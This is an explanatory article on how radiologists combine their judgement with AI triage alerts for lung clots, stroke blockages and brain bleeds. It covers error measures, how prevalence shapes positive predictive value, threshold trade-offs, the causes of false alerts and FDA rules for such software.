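# Combining radiologists' judgement with AI output: errors, false alarms and interface design

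## What the software does in the reading room and how its errors are counted

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images and write a report on each one for the clinician who asked for it. Many hospitals now run software that analyses a scan as soon as it arrives and raises an alert if it seems to show an urgent finding. Most of these programs are neural networks, which learn to recognise a finding from thousands of scans labelled by experts. Radiology uses AI more than any other field of medicine. According to Knowable Magazine, about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology. In nearly all of these uses, a person still looks at the scan and signs the report. This person, called the reader, is usually a radiologist, and the diagnosis depends on both the reader and the software.

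### Three emergencies and their scans

A pulmonary embolism (PE) is a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, often one that has travelled from a vein in the leg or pelvis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) puts the death rate above 30% without treatment and below 10% with it. The standard scan is CT pulmonary angiography (CTPA). Staff inject a dye that makes the blood vessels appear white on the scan, and the radiologist checks hundreds of cross-sections for dark gaps where a clot blocks the dye. The usual treatment is blood-thinning medication, so a patient wrongly diagnosed with PE is exposed to a risk of bleeding without any benefit.

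A large-vessel occlusion (LVO) is a blockage of a major brain artery. It causes a severe stroke, which specialists can often treat by pulling the clot out with a catheter. The scan used to look for an LVO is CT angiography, which uses dye to show the arteries of the head and neck. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Computer-Aided Detection in Endovascular Interventions* explains that minutes matter because brain cells die quickly while the artery stays blocked. If an LVO is missed, the patient can lose the chance of treatment. False alarms can bring in a stroke team at night or lead to a needless transfer. Over time they can also cause "alert fatigue", which *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* describes as clinicians responding less to real alarms after seeing many false ones.

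Intracranial haemorrhage (ICH) is bleeding inside the skull. The scan used is a head CT without dye, since fresh blood already looks brighter than brain tissue. Because the skull cannot expand, a growing bleed presses on the brain. Missing a bleed is even more dangerous if a doctor then gives the patient drugs for a clot, which make bleeding worse. A false alarm can lead a doctor to withhold those drugs from someone who needs them. Scans that show a bleed can also go unread for a long time. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) reviews one hospital deployment in which the median time to detection was 512 minutes before the hospital introduced the software.

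### From the scanner to the signed report

Suppose an emergency doctor suspects PE and orders a CTPA. The scanner sends the images to the hospital's picture archive, and the scan joins the worklist, the queue of studies waiting for a radiologist. If the patient moves during the scan, the images blur and can mislead both the radiologist and the software.

In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) measured a long, mixed reading queue at an academic hospital where three or four radiologists were typically on site to read CTPA scans. During working hours, a new study of any type arrived about every two minutes. Scans with a PE made up 15% of the CTPA scans but only about 0.3% of everything those radiologists read. Before the hospital installed triage software, which flags scans with a suspected finding so that radiologists read them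 sooner, a scan with a PE waited 69 minutes on average during working hours for its first report.

The software analyses each scan while it is waiting to be read. Typically, a neural network computes a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. A lower threshold catches more clots but raises more false alarms, and whoever sets it makes that trade-off for every later patient. Sometimes the program cannot process the images and gives no usable answer. Unless the screen distinguishes this from a negative result, a radiologist may assume the software found nothing.

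On the platform that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, a positive result moves the scan to the top of the queue and puts a bright orange alert in the reading software, with a preview of the key slice and a heat map (a colour overlay) over the suspicious region. A negative result leaves the scan where it was, with a grey indicator. Moving one scan up moves others back, so a patient whose clot the software missed may wait longer than they would have without it. A radiologist who sees the grey indicator also knows, before opening the scan, that the software found nothing.

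A person then reads the images. At a teaching hospital, this is often a resident or fellow, a doctor still in specialist training, who writes a preliminary report. A senior radiologist, the attending, reviews the scan and signs the final report. Each of them can accept or overrule the software's answer, and the attending can also overrule the trainee. The treating doctors, the last people who can change the outcome, may act on the final report, the preliminary report or, if they receive the alert directly, the alert alone.

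### The jobs regulators allow software to do

US rules, published online in the eCFR, sort this software by its job. The abbreviations in the table all begin with CAD, for computer-aided or computer-assisted.

| Job | What the software provides | What the maker must demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| Triage (CADt) | Notice that a scan may contain an urgent finding, with no mark on the original image | That triage works, for example through a shorter time to review, plus the software's accuracy on its own |
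| Marking findings (CADe) | Marks on regions that may be abnormal | That readers perform better with it |
| Characterising findings (CADx) | Information about a lesion, such as how suspicious it is for cancer | That readers perform better with it |
| Marking and characterising (CADe/x) | Both of the above | That readers detect and diagnose better with it, plus the software's accuracy on its own |

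All four rules leave the diagnosis to a clinician. Software that reads alone is a separate category and is still rare where the law permits it. Oxipit, which makes such software, says in *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* that its ChestLink product has European certification to report chest X-rays without a doctor. Another company, Vara, has European certification for a breast-screening product. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, the product may report mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, while at least one radiologist reads all the others.

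Most alerts for PE, LVO and ICH belong to the triage category. For example, the FDA cleared CuraRad-ICH, a tool for brain bleeds, under the triage rule (FDA, 2020). The maker of a triage tool has to show that urgent scans come up sooner and that the algorithm is accurate, but need not measure what radiologists decide after seeing the alert. Makers of marking tools, by contrast, have to show that readers perform better with them, though the rule accepts other kinds of test besides reader studies.

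If an alert only changes the order of the queue, the radiologist reads the same images with the same skill, just earlier. The definition in the FDA's *Product Classification* is based on this assumption, stating that triage software "does not provide information from the image analysis other than triage and notification". But an alert that names a suspected clot is hard to treat as only a scheduling tool. If it also includes a preview slice with a heat map, the radiologist knows where the suspected clot is before opening the scan, even though the original images are unmarked.

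### The FDA's 2022 notice on stroke software

By 2022, the FDA had evidence that clinicians were using large vessel occlusion (LVO) alerts as more than a scheduling aid. In April of that year, it warned health care providers in a letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), that some of them might not know the software was intended to move suspected cases forward in the queue. The agency was worried that clinicians were treating the output as a diagnosis, and it told them that the software cannot rule out an LVO. Scans without a flag stay in the queue, and an imaging physician still has to read them.

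In the letter, the FDA also told providers to find out which vessels their LVO software was designed and tested for, because it does not necessarily cover every artery in the brain. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* cites a multi-centre evaluation in which sensitivity was above 87% for blockages in the first segment of the middle cerebral artery, a common site of LVO, but 69% for blockages in the smaller branches just beyond it. A clinician who reads a missing alert as "no blockage" is most likely to be wrong about patients with a clot in those branches, some of whom could still benefit from its removal.

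Clinicians came to treat a queueing tool as a diagnostic opinion partly because of how its alerts reach them. ACR (2023), an American College of Radiology news item on an FDA-funded study of two LVO products at two US medical centres, reports that the software commonly sends its results straight to the phones of the clinicians who decide on treatment, with little or no warning that they are for triage only. That can bypass the radiologist who would have checked the results, and the risk is greatest where no expert reader is available in real time. Time pressure probably contributes too. Vivek Bansal, a physician cited in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, attributed any over-reliance to teams trying to do right by the patient with very little time.

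The notice is evidence that the misuse was plausible enough to worry the FDA, but the agency did not say how often it happened or how many patients were harmed. Even so, the notice undercuts the assumption behind the triage rule. If clinicians treat an alert as an opinion, its effect on their decisions needs measuring as well as its effect on the queue.

### Counting the errors

The measures of error all come from one two-by-two table. In an invented example, a hospital runs PE software on 1,000 CTPA scans, of which 100 contain a clot.

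| | Clot | No clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- Prevalence is the share of scanned patients who have the condition: 100/1,000, or 10%.
- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags: 90/100, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged: 810/900, or 90%.
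- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct: 90/180, or 50%.
- False discovery rate (FDR) is the share of alerts that are wrong: 90/180, or 50%. It always equals 1 minus PPV.
- False omission rate (FOR) is the share of unflagged scans that do contain the finding: 10/820, or about 1.2%.

Radiologists need to know how likely a clot is, given an alert or no alert. PPV, FDR and FOR are closer to that question than sensitivity and specificity, which start from the patient's true condition, and nobody in the reading room knows that yet. The invented detector is about as good as a real one. Thompson and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 89.9% for BriefCase, the PE triage product at their hospital. Half of the invented detector's alerts in the table are still wrong, because patients without a clot greatly outnumber patients with one. *Impact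 of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow* reports similar figures for a working LVO tool, with a sensitivity of 96%, a specificity of 85% and a PPV of 53%, which makes the FDR 47%.

Software with a low FOR can still miss a sizeable share of clots. In the invented table, about one unflagged scan in 80 contains a clot, but those scans belong to a tenth of all the patients who have one. RT Magazine reported on a study of more than 32,000 real CTPA scans in which the software and the radiologists agreed 97.8% of the time, yet the software missed 15% of the confirmed clots, which the radiologists found.

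### Adding the reader

So far the table describes the software alone, but patients receive the radiologist's report. Suppose a radiologist reads all 1,000 scans with the alerts in view. She confirms 81 of the 90 correct alerts and finds 6 of the 10 clots that the software missed. She also accepts 9 of the 90 false alerts and reports a clot in 8 of the 810 unflagged scans without one. Her reports then identify 87 of the 100 clots and contain 17 false diagnoses. The software alone would have found 90 clots and made 90 false diagnoses. Together, the radiologist and the software have a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of about 98%, and the maker's test results include neither figure.

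Three terms describe how she uses the output. Automation bias means following automated output when it is wrong, either by acting on a false alert or by missing what the software missed. Some writers, including Knowable Magazine, call the second kind automation complacency. Automation neglect means giving the output less weight than its accuracy warrants. It could explain some of the 9 times she turned down a correct alert. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that this is possible but not always easy when the radiologist and the software disagree.

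The counts alone can't show which of these happened. The 4 clots that both she and the software missed may reflect automation bias, or they may be tiny clots that she would have missed anyway. To tell, researchers need to know what she or a comparable reader would have decided without the output. The radiologist can't tell at the time either, because she doesn't have the correct answers. The FDA made a related point in April 2026, when it refused a petition to exempt some radiology software from premarket review. The petitioner had argued that radiologists can readily detect changes in a product's safety or effectiveness by looking at the images. As Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency answered that nobody may know whether the reader's and the software's findings match the patient's disease until after a misdiagnosis.

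Separate tests of the software and the radiologist can't show how accurate they are together. A missing flag may change how hard the radiologist looks, so her chance of finding a clot on an unflagged scan may differ from her chance when she works without the software. Most studies nonetheless evaluate the algorithm in isolation, according to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026). Their combined accuracy is what matters to the patient, and the question is when the two do better than the radiologist would have done alone.

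## Why an accurate detector can be wrong in most of its alerts

Half the hypothetical PE detector's alerts were wrong, largely because most of the scans had no clot. To work out how likely an alert is to be right, a radiologist therefore needs to know how common PE is among the patients her hospital scans, as well as the maker's figures for sensitivity and specificity.

### From prevalence to PPV

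Suppose a hospital scans N patients. Of these, N × prevalence have the condition, and the software flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The other N × (1 − prevalence) patients don't have it, and the software wrongly flags a share of them equal to 1 − specificity. Dividing the correct alerts by all the alerts cancels N and gives the PPV:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

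For the invented detector, that is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%.

To see what prevalence does, hold the detector fixed and change the patients. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* pooled 11 studies with 10,937 patients and arrived at a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95% for LVO software. The studies differed widely from one another, so these figures stand for a plausible product and don't predict how any particular one will do. With them, the formula gives:

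| Prevalence of LVO | Correct alerts per 1,000 scans | False alerts per 1,000 scans | PPV | FOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 731 | 8 | 99% | 42% |
| 35% | 305 | 33 | 90% | 7% |
| 19% | 165 | 41 | 80% | 3% |
| 14% | 122 | 43 | 74% | 2% |
| 4% | 35 | 48 | 42% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 9 | 50 | 15% | 0.1% |

This detector never produces more than 50 false alerts per 1,000 scans. As prevalence falls, its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, drops mainly because there are fewer correct alerts. Below a prevalence of about 5.4%, most alerts are wrong.

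The last column shows that the absence of an alert becomes less reliable as LVO becomes more common. Unflagged scans almost never contain an LVO where the condition is rare, but 42% of them do where nearly everyone has one, even though alerts there are almost always right.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. An alert multiplies the odds of disease by the positive likelihood ratio, sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 0.87 / 0.05 = 17.4 here. At a prevalence of 4%, the odds are 1 to 24 before the alert and 17.4 to 24 after it, which is again a probability of 42%. An alert is equally strong evidence in every row of the table, so the probability of disease after an alert varies only because the starting odds do.

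### A stroke tool that one hospital withdrew

*Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2024) describes a tertiary hospital whose emergency department ran software for detecting large vessel occlusion (LVO) on CT angiograms from 48 patients with suspected stroke between 1 and 27 September 2021. Two of the patients had an LVO, and the software flagged both. Its reported specificity was 92%, but 67% of its alerts were false. The hospital had not expected this, and it stopped using the software after its radiologists came to see it as inaccurate.

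If two correct alerts make up a third of the total, the software raised six alerts, of which four were false. The specificity is then 42/46, or 91.3%. The reported 92% instead matches the overall accuracy, 44 correct answers out of 48, but the difference is too small to affect the argument.

The maker had reported a PPV of 95–98%, from samples in which 45.0–62.2% of patients had an LVO. At the hospital, about 4% did. If the lower PPV belongs to the lower prevalence, an alert in the maker's test raised the odds of LVO from 45:55 to 95:5, a factor of about 23. In the emergency department, the odds before an alert were 2 to 46, or 1 to 23, so the same factor gives a PPV of about 50%. The higher pair of figures gives 56%. Software that performed exactly as it had for the maker would therefore have been wrong in roughly half its alerts at this hospital. With only six alerts, the difference between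 the three errors expected and the four observed could easily be due to chance.

Scaringi and colleagues call this the "accuracy paradox", meaning that software can perform as advertised and still seem inaccurate to its users. They treat it as a special case of the base rate fallacy, the error of judging evidence without regard to how common the condition is. Machine-learning researchers normally use "accuracy paradox" to mean instead that a model with higher overall accuracy can be less useful. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* gives an example from screening for opioid misuse. One version of a model had an accuracy of 86.7% but missed 139 of the 226 people with a history of misuse, while a retuned version had an accuracy of 83.6% and missed 110. Similarly, a program that never raised an alert would have been right about 46 of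 the 48 patients in the stroke data, or 96%, but would have missed both strokes.

It isn't obvious that the radiologists made a mistake. Two in three alerts were wrong, and that is what a person answering them experiences. It would be a fallacy to conclude from this that the detector was poor, or that another product with similar specificity would do better. Even a good detector may not be worth keeping. The software produced about one false alert a week and two correct ones in a month, and a department might reasonably decide that this was too little benefit for the interruption. Scaringi and colleagues say only that the paradox was the "likely" reason.

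Forty-eight patients are also too few to establish how good the software was. The sensitivity rests on two patients, so its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 16% to 100%. The interval runs from 79% to 98% for the specificity and from 4% to 78% for the PPV. The case illustrates the formula in a working department, but the formula doesn't depend on it. The paper proposes giving radiologists the FDR at their own prevalence, but a single month with two cases is also too little data to estimate that prevalence.

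### Where the patients come from

The prevalence of LVO among scanned patients depends on how they were selected before the scan. *Impact of pre-test probability on AI-LVO detection* (Olivé-Gadea, Mayol and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 80 studies covering 87 groups of patients with suspected stroke. Median prevalence was 84% among patients in whom stroke specialists suspected an LVO strongly enough to consider sending them straight to the room where clots are removed. It was 35% among patients selected by prehospital severity scales. Among patients with suspected stroke of any severity, it was 19% in hospital and 14% before hospital.

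The reviewers then calculated how eight commercial LVO products would perform in these settings. At the highest prevalence, between 1 in 142 and 1 in 43 alerts would be false. Among unselected patients, the FDR would range from 17% to 54%, depending on the product and the setting. The choice of product therefore affects the FDR far more among unselected patients than at the highest prevalence, where it makes little difference. A hospital that chooses software based on results from a specialist stroke centre may be relying on the setting where the products' FDRs differ least.

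Even a prevalence estimate of 14% may be too high for some hospitals. *Prevalence of large vessel occlusions in an unselected hospital-based stroke cohort* found an LVO in 11.3% of Swedish patients with ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked artery, against 23–52% in other studies that used the same definition. Limited use of CT angiography probably hid some cases. But everyone in that group had had a stroke, whereas an emergency department also scans people whose symptoms turn out to have another cause, which lowers the prevalence further. A department that orders scans more freely will see more false alerts for every correct one, even with the same software.

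Two FDA clearance summaries for Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage show the effect in PE software. The 2024 version, for CTPA scans ordered because a doctor suspects a clot, had a sensitivity and a specificity of 94.4%. The version cleared in 2025 looks for incidental PE, a clot that happens to be visible on a scan ordered for another reason. Its sensitivity and specificity were only slightly lower, at 91.7% and 91.4%, but its stated PPV was 22.2%, compared with 74.8% for the 2024 version.

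Aidoc evidently recalculated those PPVs for prevalences closer to those in ordinary practice. More than 40% of the scans in each test set contained a clot, and at that rate each version would have a PPV above 90%. The stated figures instead match prevalences of about 15% and 2.6%. Fifteen per cent is also the share of CTPA scans with a PE at the hospital that Thompson and colleagues studied. A buyer who sees a PPV in a maker's document has to find out whether it is the raw test result or a recalculated figure.

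All these calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the patients change, an approximation that some evidence supports. *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* tested one LVO detector in two groups. The first group came largely from specialist stroke centres, and 105 of its 159 patients had an LVO. The PPV was 92%, but 25 of the 72 unflagged patients also had an LVO. In the second group, 226 consecutive patients at a single centre where LVO was less common, sensitivity and specificity held up but the PPV fell. At a prevalence of 30%, the first group's sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 71.5%.

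But the mix of cases can change along with their number. LVO software is more likely to miss blockages in the smaller arterial branches, and ACR also reported this for both products in the FDA-funded study. When specialists select patients for severe symptoms, a larger share of the blockages they see are probably in the large arteries. If so, when a product moves from a specialist centre to general use, its sensitivity falls somewhat along with the prevalence, and its PPV falls a little further than the formula predicts.

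### How much specificity a rare condition demands

Even when a condition is rare, most alerts can be correct if the software's specificity is high enough. For nine in ten alerts to be correct at a prevalence of 4%, software with a sensitivity of 87% needs a specificity of 99.6%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99.6% cuts the number of false alerts from 50 to 4 per 1,000 patients without the condition.

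Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius (2026), in *Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy for Intracranial Large- and Medium-Vessel Occlusion*, found the same specificity in working hospitals. They compared an Aidoc product with radiologists' reports on 3,031 CT angiograms from a ten-hospital region between March and July 2024. The software gave a valid answer on 2,804 scans and raised 178 correct alerts and 11 false ones. The prevalence was 8% and the PPV was 94%. With the specificity that Scaringi and colleagues' counts imply, the software would have raised about 224 false alerts on the same scans, and its PPV would have been 44%.

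This result depends partly on what the product is designed to detect. The 8% counts blockages in medium-sized arteries as well as large ones, and only 69 scans (2.5%) had an LVO. Including medium-sized arteries raises the prevalence and therefore the PPV, but blockages there are harder to detect. Sensitivity was 93% for large vessels and 76% for medium ones.

The researchers re-read only the scans that the software or the radiologist's report had marked as positive or doubtful, and did so without knowing the earlier results. They counted the rest as normal, so the study's count of blockages leaves out any that both the software and the radiologist missed.

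This limit affects some measures more than others. If the radiologists and the software had both missed another 20 blockages, the software's sensitivity would drop from 82% to 75%, while its specificity would stay at 99.6%. The FDR wouldn't change, because the researchers re-read every scan with an alert. The count of 11 false alerts is therefore reliable, but the sensitivity figures for both the software and the radiologists are best treated as upper estimates.

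*Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, a study of PE software in clinical use, has a wider gap because it did not fully re-read the scans that both the software and the report had called positive. It also notes that radiologists often overdiagnose small clots. If a radiologist went along with a false alert, the alert could therefore count as correct and raise the measured PPV. The paper correctly argues that shared errors don't affect the comparison between software and report, but they do affect the absolute PPV, which a hospital needs to judge how often to believe an alert.

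### Choosing the threshold

A product can have high specificity because its neural network separates diseased from healthy scans well, or because its threshold is high. A better network can reduce both false alarms and missed cases, whereas raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed cases.

The 2024 FDA summary for BriefCase-Triage makes the exchange unusually easy to see, because it gives the results of one PE detector at five thresholds, called operating points. Applied to 1,000 CTPA scans of which 150 contain a clot, they work out as follows:

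| Sensitivity | Specificity | Clots not flagged | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 86.7% | 1 | 113 | 57% |
| 97.7% | 91.9% | 4 | 69 | 68% |
| 94.4% (default) | 94.4% | 8 | 48 | 75% |
| 91.6% | 96.5% | 13 | 30 | 82% |
| 86.0% | 98.2% | 21 | 15 | 90% |

As sensitivity is lowered, each further reduction removes fewer false alerts for every additional clot it leaves unflagged. Going from the most sensitive setting to the next one removes about 45 false alerts and leaves three more clots unflagged, or 16 false alerts removed for each clot. The last step removes 15 false alerts and leaves eight more clots unflagged, or fewer than two for each clot.

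Which row is best depends on how bad an unflagged clot is compared with a false alert. A radiologist still reads the scan, so an unflagged clot isn't necessarily missed. If a hospital considers an unflagged clot as bad as 20 false alerts, the most sensitive setting does the least total harm. If it considers an unflagged clot only as bad as one false alert, the most specific setting does. The best setting also depends on prevalence. With the same weight of 20 but only 30 clots per 1,000 scans, the setting with 91.6% sensitivity is the best of the five. A threshold that suits an emergency department full of patients with chest pain can therefore be wrong for a clinic where clots are rare, even if both consider an unflagged clot equally bad.

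In practice, the manufacturer makes most of this choice. Aidoc chose its default setting to maximise sensitivity and specificity together, which ignores local prevalence and how much harm each type of error does. It chose the other four settings to maximise either sensitivity or specificity while keeping the other statistically above 80%, the performance goal in its test. The summary does not specify whether the hospital or Aidoc picks among the five settings at each site. Hospitals that want to tune their software should therefore find out which settings exist and who can change them before they buy it.

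The 80% goal applies to sensitivity and specificity, and the summary gives no goal for PPV. At a prevalence of 4%, a product that scored exactly 80% on both would be wrong in 86% of its alerts. The test also excluded scans with motion blur, severe metal artefacts or badly timed dye. Hospitals still have to read such scans, and these faults can cause false alerts.

A detector's error rates depend on how the scans are made as well as on the alert threshold. A summary published by the FDA (2023) gives figures for Annalise Enterprise, a triage product for brain bleeds. For bleeding into the space around the brain, raising the threshold on the software's score from 0.014 to 0.083 lowered the sensitivity from 98% to 90% and raised the specificity from 89% to 100% on thinly sliced scans. For bleeds that collect between the brain and the skull, a single threshold of 0.060 gave a sensitivity of 91%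 on scans with slices up to 1.5 mm thick and 82% on scans with thicker slices. A hospital that changes the slice thickness of its head scans may therefore change how many bleeds the software misses, even if it keeps the same threshold.

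## What the software mistakes for a clot or a bleed, and what false alarms cost the reader

Prevalence and specificity determine how many false alerts a radiologist sees, while anatomy and scan quality determine which scans cause them. In all three emergencies, the software looks for a pattern of bright and dark areas that the disease produces, but harmless things in the body can produce the same pattern. The radiologist sees this pattern too, but also knows why the doctor ordered the scan, can compare the scan with an earlier one and can often tell if the patient moved.

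### Stroke: narrowed arteries and technical faults

On a CT angiogram, an open artery is bright with dye. At a blockage the bright line stops, and the branches beyond it are faint or missing. *RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection* (Ha, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) compared two products that look for this in different ways. It tested them on 176 consecutive patients with suspected stroke at a South Korean hospital, 53 of whom had a large vessel occlusion (LVO). RAPID CTA follows a fixed rule. It measures the dye-filled vessels in each half of the brain, and in this study a scan counted as positive if one side measured less than 60% of the other. JLK LVO is a neural network that traces the arteries and estimates the probability of a blockage.

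Both products found 83% of the blockages, but RAPID CTA raised 13 false alerts and JLK LVO raised 5. Their overall accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and JLK staff co-wrote the paper. An experienced neuroradiologist reviewed every error. Five of RAPID CTA's false alerts came from look-alikes, mainly arteries that fatty deposits had severely narrowed but not closed. Three came from technical faults, a category that includes poor dye filling, metal from earlier stents or coils, and vessels that the software had misidentified. The reviewer could not explain the other five.

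Three of JLK LVO's five false alerts were technical. RAPID CTA also flagged the other two patients, a 77-year-old man with a moderately narrowed artery and a 63-year-old man with a small bleed and no narrowing. Across both products, six of the 18 false alerts came from look-alikes and six from technical faults, and the expert could not explain the other six. These counts don't support the paper's conclusion that most false alerts came from look-alikes. Training radiologists to recognise the usual causes would therefore help with only some false alerts.

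The software can mistake a narrowed artery for a blocked one because less dye gets through, so the vessels beyond it look sparse. A radiologist can follow the artery slice by slice and find the thin line of dye that shows it is open. She also has more images. The Korean hospital took three rounds of angiogram images and a perfusion scan, which maps blood flow through the brain tissue, but both products analysed only the first round.

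Earlier scans can matter even when the software correctly detects a blocked artery. Four of the 53 patients with an LVO had old blockages and no new stroke. The accuracy figures count an alert for one of these patients as correct, even though there is no emergency. A radiologist who had an earlier scan showing the same blockage would know this at once.

An older comparison shows how differently two products can balance false alerts against missed blockages. Schlossman, Ro and colleagues (2022), in *Head-to-head comparison of commercial artificial intelligence solutions*, tested an earlier version of RAPID against CINA LVO, a neural network, on 253 scans from a Californian stroke centre. CINA had a higher PPV than RAPID (0.85 against 0.45) but a lower sensitivity (0.76 against 0.90). With CINA, the radiologists would have had 28 fewer false alerts and four more unflagged blockages. Two of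 the paper's authors owned stock in CINA's maker.

Narrowing and other changes in artery width caused 15 of RAPID's 32 false alerts and all four of CINA's. Badly timed dye caused another six of RAPID's. Both papers point out that narrowed brain arteries are more common in Asian populations, so a product may have a lower specificity at a hospital in Seoul than at one in Stockholm. This is another reason not to treat the specificity a maker reports as fixed.

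### Brain bleeds: other things that look bright

Fresh blood looks bright on a head CT because it is denser than brain tissue. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) defines a bleed as an area above 60 Hounsfield units (the scale of CT density) "without an alternative explanation". Software can measure density very well, but it is less good at ruling out alternative explanations, which is why most of the false alerts occur.

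Two studies sorted these alerts by cause. Antulov and colleagues studied 844 emergency head CTs taken in Denmark in 2021 and analysed with RAPID ICH. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026) ran an Aidoc product on 2,153 emergency scans in Geneva without showing its output to the radiologists.

| What the software took for blood | Denmark (203 false alerts) | Geneva (101 false alerts) |
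|---|---|---|
| Thickened folds of the brain's outer membrane | 71 | 35 |
| Calcium deposits | 76 | 10 |
| Tumours and other dense masses (in Denmark, also changes after surgery) | 24 | 16 |
| Blood vessels | 18 | 10 |
| Artefacts, such as streaks caused by dense bone | 14 | 16 |
| Other | 0 | 14 |

The membrane folds run between the two halves of the brain and above the cerebellum. When one thickens, it forms a bright line that looks like a thin layer of blood. In Geneva, the software also missed 19 fresh bleeds that were 2–5 mm thick, most of them along these folds. Raising the threshold would therefore remove false alerts there but might miss more real bleeds, and a radiologist who learns to dismiss every alert at a fold will sometimes dismiss a real bleed.

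Calcium deposits become more common with age, and the median age of the Danish patients was 67. Most of the deposits were in the choroid plexus, the tissue that makes the fluid around the brain. Calcium was also the leading cause of false alerts in *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, a study of head injuries, accounting for 16 of 46. A deposit usually looks the same from one year to the next, so a reader can recognise it in seconds by checking an earlier scan.

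Pedrini and colleagues argue that radiologists easily recognise such look-alikes. Results from their own hospital support this, as residents there made about 8 false diagnoses of bleeding where the software made 101. But the first-year resident in the Danish study reported a bleed on 72 of the 781 scans that had none, compared with 203 for the software. This was a single trainee reading anonymised images in thick slices, so the result is weak evidence about residents in general, but it suggests that false alerts are most likely to mislead those who have read the fewest scans.

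A radiologist can also use the patient's history to explain an alert. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* tested software on 495 scans taken after patients had clots treated through a catheter. The software wrongly flagged 46 of the 298 scans without bleeding, while the routine reports were wrong about 11. Most of the software's errors occurred where dead brain tissue, which looks dark, lay next to tissue of normal or slightly raised density. The normal tissue looked bright only by comparison. A radiologist who knows that the patient has just had a stroke expects to see this contrast.

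In Geneva, 37 of the 101 false alerts were in patients scanned for a suspected stroke from a blocked artery. These patients could be denied clot-dissolving treatment if a doctor believed the alert.

### A conflicting count and a desktop widget

At the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Emily Mungovan and colleagues presented a study of ICH alerts across a network of emergency departments. According to the abstract, which Aidoc has posted on its website, the departments performed 14,707 head CTs in 2024 and the software flagged 632 of them. The researchers left out scans from 10 p.m. to 7:30 a.m., when radiologists had no access to the AI. Calcium deposits, tumours, changes after surgery, and artefacts from motion or dense bone again caused the false alerts.

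The abstract reports 243 false alerts, or 38% of the 632, but also gives a PPV of 72.2%. These figures conflict, because 243 false alerts out of 632 would make the PPV 61.6%. The stated PPV would be correct if the software raised 632 correct alerts and 243 false ones, 875 in total. That explanation is more likely, but the abstract clearly describes the 632 as all the alerts. The published figures therefore leave the FDR at either 28% or 38%.

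The hospitals also had a way to make checking false alerts faster. Carey's *Widget helps alleviate false-positive AI results for ICH* describes a small window on the radiologist's desktop that shows the alert and the flagged image, so she can check them without opening the full study. If the heat map covers an obvious calcium deposit, she can go back to what she was reading within seconds.

The radiologist can tell from such a glance that the alert was wrong, but not that the scan is normal. There may be a bleed on a slice that the widget doesn't display, and Pedrini and colleagues note that the software may mark only one of several bleeds. She still has to read the whole scan later, ideally as carefully as if she had never seen the alert.

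Mungovan and colleagues suggest that the widget may help radiologists sort cases faster, but the abstract reports no test of this. The nearest evidence is a study by Cody Savage and colleagues of 9,954 head CTs from before and after a hospital introduced ICH alerts in a pop-up widget. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* reports that radiologists were no more accurate with the alerts. Diagnostic Imaging adds that radiologists' specificity was higher without the alerts. The study tested the alerts and the widget together, so it can't show whether the alerts would have done worse without a widget.

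### Lung clots: branching vessels, veins and breathing

In the lungs, the software searches for a dark gap in the dye. Song, Wang and colleagues describe how one current product does this in *Commercial artificial intelligence–assisted performance and interpretation time of first-on-call radiology residents*. One neural network outlines the lung's blood vessels, a second picks out the arteries and any possible clots inside them, and a third scores each candidate to discard false ones.

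Several things can look like a clot. Dye reaches the veins after the arteries, so if the scanner starts early, a vein that hasn't filled can look like a blocked artery. The tissue between two branches of an artery can appear as a dark spot inside the vessel. Breathing blurs a small bright artery into the dark lung around it. A lymph node pressed against an artery can look like a clot on its wall.

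Zsarnoczay, Rapaka and colleagues, in *Accuracy of a deep neural network for automated pulmonary embolism detection*, counted such causes for a Siemens prototype. On 903 scans, 110 of them with a PE, it raised 39 false alerts:

- turbulent blood flow and branching vessels: 9
- lung tissue filled with fluid or other material, as in pneumonia: 6
- masses in the lung: 6
- breathing: 4
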